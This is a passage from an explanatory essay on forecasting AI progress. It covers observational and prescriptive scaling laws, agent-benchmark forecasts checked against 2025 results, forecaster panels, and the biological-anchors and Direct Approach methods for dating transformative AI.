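3. Within each family, fit a straight line relating each measure to the logarithm of training compute.
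4. Using all the families together, fit an S-curve relating the three measures to the score on the task of interest.

In symbols, the last two steps are

S = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β · S + α)

where C is training compute, S is the set of capability measures, β · S is a weighted sum of them, and σ is the logistic function. The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all of them. The method therefore assumes that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general capability, but that models with the same capability measures will get the same score on a given task.

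The differences in efficiency are large. By the main capability measure, a Falcon model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with about 40 per cent of that compute. If x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the measure is 0.52x − 0.92 for Meta's Llama 2 family and 0.29x − 0.44 for the Falcon family. The Falcon model has x = 3 and a measure of 0.43, which Llama 2 reaches at x = 2.6, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Ruan and colleagues do a similar conversion with all three measures, so they can plot every model on one axis.

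To test the method, they fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. Four of the tasks were BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. Taking the square root of the reported mean squared errors gives these typical errors, in percentage points:

| Task | Using capability measures | Using training compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
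| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

For the two language tasks, the fit used models with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the limit to a quarter of that, because too many models below the original limit could already solve them. They also dropped GSM8K from the eight benchmarks, because a model that can solve its word problems can probably already do basic arithmetic such as subtraction.

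The comparison with compute somewhat favors their method, because it pools model families known to differ in efficiency. However, they published their curves in May 2024, and by September they had tested them on 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the predictions were accurate for these too, which is better evidence than a test on models that already existed when they designed the method.

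They also predicted scores on two collections of tasks for AI agents, with errors of about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. These are much weaker tests of the forecasting method, because only two models were held out for AgentBench (GPT-4 and Claude 2) and only GPT-4 for AgentBoard.

The method can also estimate how much a known technique will help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores for models that answered directly and another for models prompted to write out their reasoning. For a model equivalent to a Llama 2 trained with 10²³ FLOP, the curves give 7 per cent without written reasoning and 19 per cent with it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they give 18 and 64 per cent. Once the technique had been invented, a forecaster with results from small models could therefore have seen that it would matter more as models improved.

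The method's main weakness for dated forecasts is that it derives a model's capability measures from benchmark scores, which do not exist until someone has built the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that extending an existing family's line to more compute instead would underestimate future scores, because it ignores the better training methods of later families. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested simple prompting, not methods that use a lot of computing power to answer each question. They also did not account for benchmark questions that had leaked into training data, or for differences in efficiency within a family.

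### From release dates to agent scores

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the best agents' scores without knowing how much compute future models would use. They compared six methods, each of which predicts the benchmark score from either training compute or release date, directly or through one of two intermediate measures.

One of these measures is the main component from Ruan's method. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which is calculated from people's choices of the better of two models' answers. The two-step methods fit a straight line from compute or date to the intermediate measure, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. They fit the line only to models that were the best of their time or the best for their compute, but fit the S-curve to all the models.

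For the back-test, they sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated the process. The typical errors for the best models, averaged over six benchmarks and given in percentage points, were:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
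| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the best predictor here, although it was the worst when the test included all models. Developers continually release weak models, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its performance, but the best available model improves fairly steadily. The table is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead because it covers very few models and some of the test periods were only two months long.

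For the forecasts themselves, Pimpale's team used release date and Elo rating, because both were public for nearly all leading models. They chose three benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which an agent has to fix a fault in real software.
- Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- RE-Bench consists of open-ended research problems in machine learning. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and 1 matches human experts.

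An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions for using them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple scaffold, but 62.2 per cent with the best public one. The team therefore made one forecast for simple agents and another for the best agents. For RE-Bench, they made only the simple-agent forecast because there were no public results from heavily optimized agents.

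Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores reported by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Forecast for simple agents, January 2026 | Forecast for best agents, January 2026 | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The forecasts for simple agents are harder to judge because the reported scores are the best that anyone achieved, not scores from the team's own scaffold. Those best scores were about 27 points above the simple-agent forecasts on both benchmarks.

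RE-Bench was the largest miss. The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, and the forecast implied a rise of 0.12, but the score rose by 0.52 to 1.13. The forecast date for matching human experts was December 2026, about a year too late. The actual date fell within the 95 per cent range, but that range was very wide, running from August 2025 to May 2033. The score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if tested.

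Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This may explain why the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low. Much less work had also gone into agents for Cybench, so its best public scores were probably further below what the models could do.

On SWE-bench Verified, flaws in the benchmark may have held scores down. The S-curve assumed that a perfect agent could score 100 per cent, but the many models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the gap, since earlier analyses suggested that only 5 to 10 per cent were faulty. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems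 or 16 per cent of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so the final 80.9 per cent is an uncertain measure of programming ability. The six-point error therefore doesn't show that the forecast was too optimistic about what agents could do.

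### The upper boundary of scores at a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute, which is a more useful question for planning. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested over 2,000 more models. Most of the models had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or specialize after it has learned to predict text.

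Their curve is a boundary that 98 per cent of models at a given compute should fall on or below. It has the form

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log C)

where C is the compute used to train the original model, y₀ is the lowest value of the boundary and L is how far it can rise. The constants a and b set its position and steepness. To place the curve near the top of the data, the fit penalizes a score above it 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below. Using the 98 per cent level instead of the highest score stops a few unusual models from determining the curve.

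At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundaries are:

| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (difficult BIG-Bench tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 54% |
| MUSR (reasoning about long texts) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To see whether the boundary changes over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On MATH Level 5 the boundary kept rising, and on IFEval there was a smaller shift in the earliest comparison.

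The difference between the tasks fits the Minerva result. Models that have only learned to predict text already score close to the boundary on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, so post-training can raise those scores more. A developer can therefore improve mathematics scores a great deal without much more pretraining compute, and a forecast based on that compute will miss the improvement.

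The stability on the other four tasks is only limited evidence that the boundary can be forecast. An error of 2 percentage points is large when only 2 per cent of models should be above the boundary, since the actual share could be 4 per cent. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six tasks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The first period included everything up to June 2024, but the later periods were only three months long. Zhang's team also restricted these tests to amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so the tests did not cover extrapolation to larger models.

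The boundary is a reasonable estimate of what a developer can achieve with current methods at a familiar scale. If someone finds a much better method, more new models than expected will exceed that estimate, and the researchers will have to refit the boundary. The boundary is therefore useful for detecting a change in the trend, but not for predicting one.

### How panels of forecasters have done

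Forecasters can allow for factors that no curve includes, such as new training methods and developers' incentives, but some panels have done so more accurately than others.

In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) made predictions and tried to persuade each other. It asked about MATH and MMLU scores in 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH at 55 per cent, less than 5 points above the score that Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt thinks they didn't know about the Minerva result. The experts' median forecast was 80 per cent by the final stage.

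When Steinhardt assessed the tournament in August 2023, the results were not yet known, so he compared its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance that the top MATH score would exceed the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' final forecast, and a 50 per cent chance that the top MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile were 15 per cent for MATH and 30 per cent for MMLU. If the groups' ranges were right, all four chances should have been about 5 per cent. This suggests that both groups expected too little progress or made their ranges too narrow, though the Metaculus forecasts could also have been wrong.

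In 2023, the MATH score was within the range Hypermind's forecasters had predicted, but the MMLU score was far above that range. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5 per cent. Steinhardt had already pointed out that this looked too low, because combining Chinchilla's results with Minerva's on science subjects would have given 74.2 per cent. Over the two years, three of Hypermind's four forecasts for MATH and MMLU were much too low.

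A larger survey did better on scores for the end of 2025. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. During that time OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best reported scores on several benchmarks. Epoch AI reports these results:

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
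| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's forecast for RE-Bench was nearly exact, while Pimpale's curve was far too low. Respondents with high forecasts had argued that reasoning models would suit the benchmark's tasks and that developers would work hard on them. Pimpale's formula included neither consideration. But on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the survey and the formula were off by similar amounts in the same directions.

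Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because these could suggest that a model was dangerous. Epoch AI thinks this was one reason the forecast was too low. Other respondents said the benchmark was hard but did not extrapolate from its existing trend.

The announcement of o3 moved the median forecast for FrontierMath from about 30 per cent below the final result to about 10 per cent above it. OpenAI reported a score of around 25 per cent for o3, but the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7 per cent. Epoch AI's tests determined the final result, so forecasters who started from OpenAI's figure started too high.

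Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70 and 87 per cent of the ranges contained it. This is good calibration, although five benchmarks in one year are too few to establish a track record. Respondents were less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

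The respondents were not typical experts. The organizers recruited most of them through their own social media posts and newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines that could outperform human workers at every task by 2030. So their success is little reason to trust the median expert, who may expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

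## Dating transformative AI from scaling laws

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No benchmark score marks its arrival, so to date it from a scaling law, a forecaster needs a threshold in training compute. Ajeya Cotra based her threshold on the human brain, while Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's Direct Approach bases it on how hard it is to tell a model's writing from a person's. Both forecasts then predict when somebody will be able to afford that much compute.

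### From the brain to training compute

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander (2022) recounts in *Biological Anchors*. She announced the result in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that her estimates were "very much in flux". The forecast still became influential. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) called it the forecast he found most informative on the subject.

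Cotra asked in what year a project could afford to train a single model that would transform the world. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lays out her method. She first estimated how much compute such a model would need with the algorithms of 2020. Her main estimates multiply three quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. Cotra assumed that F would be roughly what the brain performs.
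- D is the number of data points in training. Bigger models need more data, so Cotra used a scaling law to estimate D from the number of parameters. For the parameters, she assumed the same ratio to F as in existing neural networks.
- H is the effective horizon, in subjective seconds. It measures how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait months.

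Suppose, for illustration, that F is 10¹⁶ and D is 10¹⁴. Training then takes 10³⁰ FLOP if the effective horizon is one second, 3.6 × 10³³ if it is an hour and about 3 × 10³⁷ if it is a year. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, so she split this estimate into three. She added three more estimates based on other readings of the biology:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
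|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

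The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The evolution anchor assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The direct calculation for the lifetime anchor gave 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raised this figure because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and because a requirement that low would imply a substantial chance that existing systems were already transformative.

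David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, was most critical of this "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). One alternative is to treat the anchors as separate measurements of the same quantity and give more weight to the precise ones. Suppose one anchor gives an estimate of 10³⁰ and another 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Combining them this way gives 10³³, give or take 0.7 orders of magnitude, although both anchors make 10³³ very unlikely. Cotra's average keeps both possibilities open, which makes more sense for rival hypotheses. But the resulting distribution is very wide, and its shape depends on weights she had to choose by judgement.

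### From compute to a probability for each year

Cotra projected what developers could afford using three trends:

- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- **Prices.** The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- **Spending.** Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025. It then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy.

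After 2025, the three trends together increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the compute distribution below what a project could afford by then. This came to about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

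In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training with short horizons would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

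Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, thought the whole method was unsound. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, opens with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that we can learn very little from the brain's computation about how much a developer will need, because that depends on the developer's algorithms. A new kind of algorithm could lower the requirement by an unknown amount, and a forecast that assumes steady algorithmic progress would miss this. He also expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did.

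The width of Cotra's distribution gives the first argument some support. The medians for her anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, crossing those 13 orders of magnitude takes about 33 years. So someone who accepts that one of the anchors is right but doesn't know which can date transformative AI only to within several decades.

One reply from defenders of the method is that it answers a limited question. Epoch AI's summary describes the date for training one huge model with known methods as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI, since somebody may find a cheaper way. This is reasonable, but then the median of 2052 should be later than a forecaster's own best guess, and Cotra's best guess was almost the same year. She did think that unforeseen obstacles such as regulation made the model too optimistic about the near term.

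In a discussion published in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Cotra also replied that past rates of algorithmic progress already include the effect of inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Extending those rates therefore allows for more inventions of that size, but not for a much larger one, which Yudkowsky thought likely. Carl Shulman suggested that a sudden bend in the loss curves for automated programming or competition mathematics would favour Yudkowsky's view, if it came from a single discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer. Yudkowsky agreed that his view made such bends more likely, but did not predict any within the next three years.

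Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, defended the framework in the comments on Cotra's announcement. He thought her compute estimates were too high, but pointed out that anyone could replace them and keep the rest of the framework. Someone who believes that data is the main constraint can raise the requirement and enter a trend for data collection instead. The framework's method of calculation can still be used this way, but most of Yudkowsky's point about the brain stands, because users have to get the requirement from another source.

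### Which inputs proved wrong

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score Cotra's date, but some of her inputs can be checked. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) checks them using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch's data. Crox was assessing a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, but most of his criticisms apply to both models.

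Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. They left out the trend towards longer training runs, which gave developers more compute from the same number of chips. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to grow about 30 per cent a year, but Crox's figure is 200 per cent. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected.

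A simple calculation shows how much each error matters. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so in 2020 the medium-horizon anchor was 11 orders of magnitude away. With constant growth and no limits on spending or prices, the gap closes as follows:

| Inputs | Growth in physical compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 2040 |
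| Corrected physical compute only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 2036 |
| Corrected efficiency only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 2032 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 2031 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nearly all of the difference, which supports Alexander's conclusion that this one input caused most of the error. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model, the model gave 2030. Cotra's assumption of slower growth after 2025 also mattered. If growth falls from 3.6-fold to 2.5-fold in that year, the date in the first row of the table moves from 2040 to about 2046.

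Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They retrained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The compute required fell 44-fold over that period, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model nobody has built. They might also have to solve several separate problems, such as vision and motor control, before the total compute required halved.

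A little under a third of the error, measured in doublings per year, came from this adjustment, and the rest came from the image-recognition figure itself. Alexander attributes the low figure to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the compute savings, but they still had many to find on the hardest tasks. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, though his main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation.

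Cotra also entered algorithmic progress and hardware prices as fixed trends instead of ranges. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-wrote the agent forecasts in the previous section, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. A range that included Crox's figure would have put more probability on early dates. Current estimates of algorithmic progress are also uncertain, so the corrected date of 2030 needs a range too.

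Alexander is less critical of the anchors because he thinks the high and low ones roughly cancel, so keeping only the middle ones would barely change the result. This is true of the average, but the choice of anchor still matters. Moving from the short-horizon to the long-horizon median raises the requirement 100,000-fold, which takes nine years to meet at 3.6-fold annual growth and five at 10.7-fold.

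He also rules out the lowest horizons using the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by the research organization METR. Agents could already do tasks that take people hours, yet had not transformed the economy. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon describes how much data each training signal requires. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, which has a very short effective horizon, can do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this favours Cotra's 2022 view that short-horizon training may be enough, although developers now also train agents on longer tasks.

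In his main argument, Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm but did not say when it would come. Alexander finds that none has appeared since 2020, which is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky. The closest candidate is the faster growth in task length from around 2024, when developers began giving models more computing power to work through each answer. Alexander thinks this speedup was too small to explain Cotra's error. Yudkowsky had also argued that people would look for new methods if existing ones were slow to produce results, so transformative AI would arrive before 2050 either way. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up well.

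### How much evidence each token gives a judge

The Direct Approach, which Barnett (2023) explains in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, takes its threshold from the loss formula instead of the brain. In 2021, he had extrapolated trends in language-model performance to an estimated human level of prediction, which he equated with the entropy of text. Under the Chinchilla formula, however, the loss reaches its floor only with infinite compute, so he needed to know how close to the floor is close enough.

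His answer uses a judge who reads a text one token at a time and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the probability p that a person would write each token and the probability q that the model would. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by p/q, which adds ln(p/q) to the log odds.

Suppose that a person would continue a sentence with word A 60 per cent of the time and word B 40 per cent of the time, while a model would choose A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. Seeing A multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by 1.5, which adds 0.405 nats to the log odds, and seeing B subtracts the same amount. If a person did write the text, the average gain is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.081 nats.

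The average gain over a whole text is the reducible loss:

average of ln(p/q) = average of (−ln q) − average of (−ln p) = L − E

The average of −ln q over human text is L, the model's loss. The average of −ln p is the entropy of the text, which the Chinchilla formula estimates as E. So a model with a reducible loss of 0.25 nats gives the judge 0.25 nats of evidence per token, and

tokens needed ≈ ln(required odds) / (L − E)

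An ideal judge needs ln 10, or 2.30, nats of evidence to reach odds of 10 to 1. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats per token with the constants printed in its paper, so the judge needs about 9 tokens. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss is 0.157 and the judge needs about 15 tokens. Odds of 100 to 1 would take twice as many.

Barnett derives this from a standard statistical test in which the judge keeps reading until the odds cross a threshold. The basic test assumes that successive observations are independent, but words in a text are not. He therefore uses a theorem that the average evidence per token in a long sequence still settles at a fixed value if the statistics of the text don't drift.

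Rare but obvious mistakes make a model easier to detect than its loss implies. The loss measures evidence in text written by people. When the model wrote the text, the relevant quantity is the reverse divergence, which the loss doesn't measure. Suppose a model copies people perfectly, except that one token in 100 is a blunder no person would make. Its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats, which suggests that the judge needs 230 tokens. But a judge who reads the model's own text will meet a blunder after about 100 tokens on average, and can then be certain that a model wrote it.

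### The slower human judge and the length of a paper

Human judges don't know the exact probability of every token, so they need more text than the ideal judge. The Direct Approach multiplies the ideal judge's number of tokens by a slowdown factor. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023), this factor has a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch polled its own staff for these figures because nobody had reliable measurements. With a factor of 53 and the printed constants, Chinchilla could pass as human for about 500 tokens.

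Barnett suggests choosing the factor by judging how much text Chinchilla can write coherently. Someone who thinks it can write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post should choose a factor of at least 10 but less than 50.

The threshold for transformative AI is a model that can pass as a human expert for the length of a scientific paper. Barnett and Besiroglu chose science because they think automating it is the most likely way for software alone to be transformative. Epoch AI estimates that a typical paper has 5,600 tokens, but uses an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000. The model then needs

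reducible loss = 2.30 × slowdown factor / length of text

For a typical paper and a factor of 53, this is 2.30 × 53 / 5,600, or 0.022 nats per token. The Chinchilla formula, with the best division between parameters and data, then gives the compute:

| Length of text (tokens) | Slowdown factor | Required reducible loss | Compute with printed constants (FLOP) | Compute with corrected constants (FLOP) |
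|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 53 | 0.022 | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 21,000 | 53 | 0.0058 | 2 × 10³⁴ | 6 × 10³¹ |
| 5,600 | 10 | 0.0041 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10³² |
| 5,600 | 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0004 | 6 × 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Making the text ten times longer, or the judge ten times faster, cuts the permitted reducible loss to a tenth. Because loss falls slowly with compute, reaching that lower loss takes about three million times as much compute under the printed constants and 400,000 times as much under the corrected ones. Barnett's central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he thought 10⁴⁰ was a reasonable hard upper limit.

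### Why the result is an upper bound

Barnett argues that a model must be competent if its writing is indistinguishable from that of human scientists, but that a competent model may still be distinguishable. If a model were worse than the scientists in some way that showed in its writing, a judge could use that weakness to identify it. A judge could also identify a model because it is better than people or writes in a different style. Developers therefore don't need to match human text to build transformative AI. They may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers, and AI could also transform the economy by some route other than science.

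Epoch AI makes two adjustments for this. It first lowers the probability of requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, since training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. It then multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. A requirement of 10³², seven orders of magnitude above 10²⁵, becomes 10³⁰. The fraction reflects a belief that the bound is no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, and no measurement supports five sevenths over any other fraction.

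### The dates and how far they move

The rest of the model follows Cotra's, with projections for spending, hardware and algorithms, but most of its inputs are ranges instead of fixed numbers. In May 2023, its median date for transformative AI was 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI's page now gives 2029, with a 57 per cent chance by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050. The changes it lists include a new adjustment for the upper bound and revised rates for spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI says the output shows what existing trends imply and is not its overall view. Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he considered it better than Cotra's.

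Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tested how much the date depends on the two inputs nobody has measured. The version it used had a median of 2033:

| Change to the inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| None (slowdown factor mostly between 6.6 and 433) | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor mostly between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor mostly between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| Text ten times longer | 2057 |

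Changes in the other direction had less effect, because the model already assumes that 10²⁵ FLOP is not enough. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. A reader of Barnett's post put Barnett's central range into Davidson's model, where 10³⁰ FLOP gave a date of 2029 and 10³⁵ gave 2044.

The corrected Chinchilla constants bring the date forward. Convergence Analysis ran Epoch's published code with both sets:

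| | Printed constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute required (FLOP) | 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |

The code differs from the interactive model, so the ten-year shift is more informative than the dates. The shift comes mostly from the higher exponents and partly from the higher floor. Epoch AI's page may contain another error, since it gives the constant A as 306 and the Chinchilla paper gives 406. If the model uses 306, the error more than halves the estimated compute.

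The projections for spending and algorithms also matter. The XPT comparison ran the model using forecasts of some of its inputs from the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. The model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65 per cent with the experts'. When asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75 per cent and the experts 16 per cent. Both groups expected much slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency than Epoch did, and the comparison attributes most of the gap between their model results and Epoch's to this. But slower growth can't explain why their direct answers were so much lower than their model results, because their inputs already included it. They may have doubted that enough compute would produce transformative AI, or may not have worked out what their separate forecasts implied together.

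### Whether the assumptions hold

The derivation holds only if E is the true entropy of text. A reader of Barnett's post objected that E is only the loss that one kind of model, trained in one way, would approach in the limit. Barnett replied that a sufficiently flexible model would approach the true entropy, but agreed that real models might not. For example, a model with a limited context window can't use clues from text before that window.

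Small errors in E are serious because the target is so close to the floor. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than any required reducible loss in the table. If the true entropy is 0.03 nats lower than the fitted floor, even a model with infinite compute would give an ideal judge 0.03 nats of evidence per token, and the judge would identify it within about 77 tokens. A human judge who is 53 times slower would need about 4,100 tokens, which is less than a typical paper. No amount of compute would reach the threshold, so the result would not be an upper bound. If the fitted floor is too low instead, the threshold is easier to reach than the table suggests.

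The law also has to hold far outside its data. The easiest case in the table takes six million times Chinchilla's compute under the printed constants and about 60,000 times under the corrected ones. A sharp bend in that range would invalidate the estimate, and it might not be predictable from smaller models. The supply of text is another constraint. The best division of compute would require about 16 quadrillion training tokens under the printed constants and 290 trillion under the corrected ones, while Finnveden thought in 2020 that developers could find more than ten trillion. The law also describes internet text, and its floor and exponents could differ for scientific papers.

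If an ideal judge can't tell a model's text from human writing, that is a strong sign of ability, because the judge would eventually detect any consistent defect. Passing as human is a weaker sign when the judge is a person. A model that just meets the human threshold leaves 0.022 nats of evidence per token, or 122 nats over a 5,600-token paper, which would let an ideal judge identify it with odds of about 10⁵³ to 1. The model counts as competent only because people miss most of that evidence, and they could be missing the most important defects, such as a calculation that doesn't work or a result no experiment would confirm.

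A paper is also only the end product of research. Barnett assumes that a model able to write good papers reliably must be able to do the steps behind them, such as devising experiments and collecting data. This may hold for theoretical work, where a reader can check the whole argument on the page, but a judge who sees only the text of an experimental paper can't tell whether anyone ran the experiment. One of his readers also objected that important new papers differ from earlier ones. A model could match typical scientific writing and still be unable to produce the rare papers that advance a field.

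## Forecasting after reasoning models: training compute, dates and capability indices

Cotra's forecast and the Direct Approach both measure the distance to transformative AI in training compute. Until 2024, nearly all training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws describe only pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Since then, much of the progress has come from two other uses of compute. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes successful approaches more likely. The other is the computation a finished model uses for each answer.

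### Better models from less pretraining

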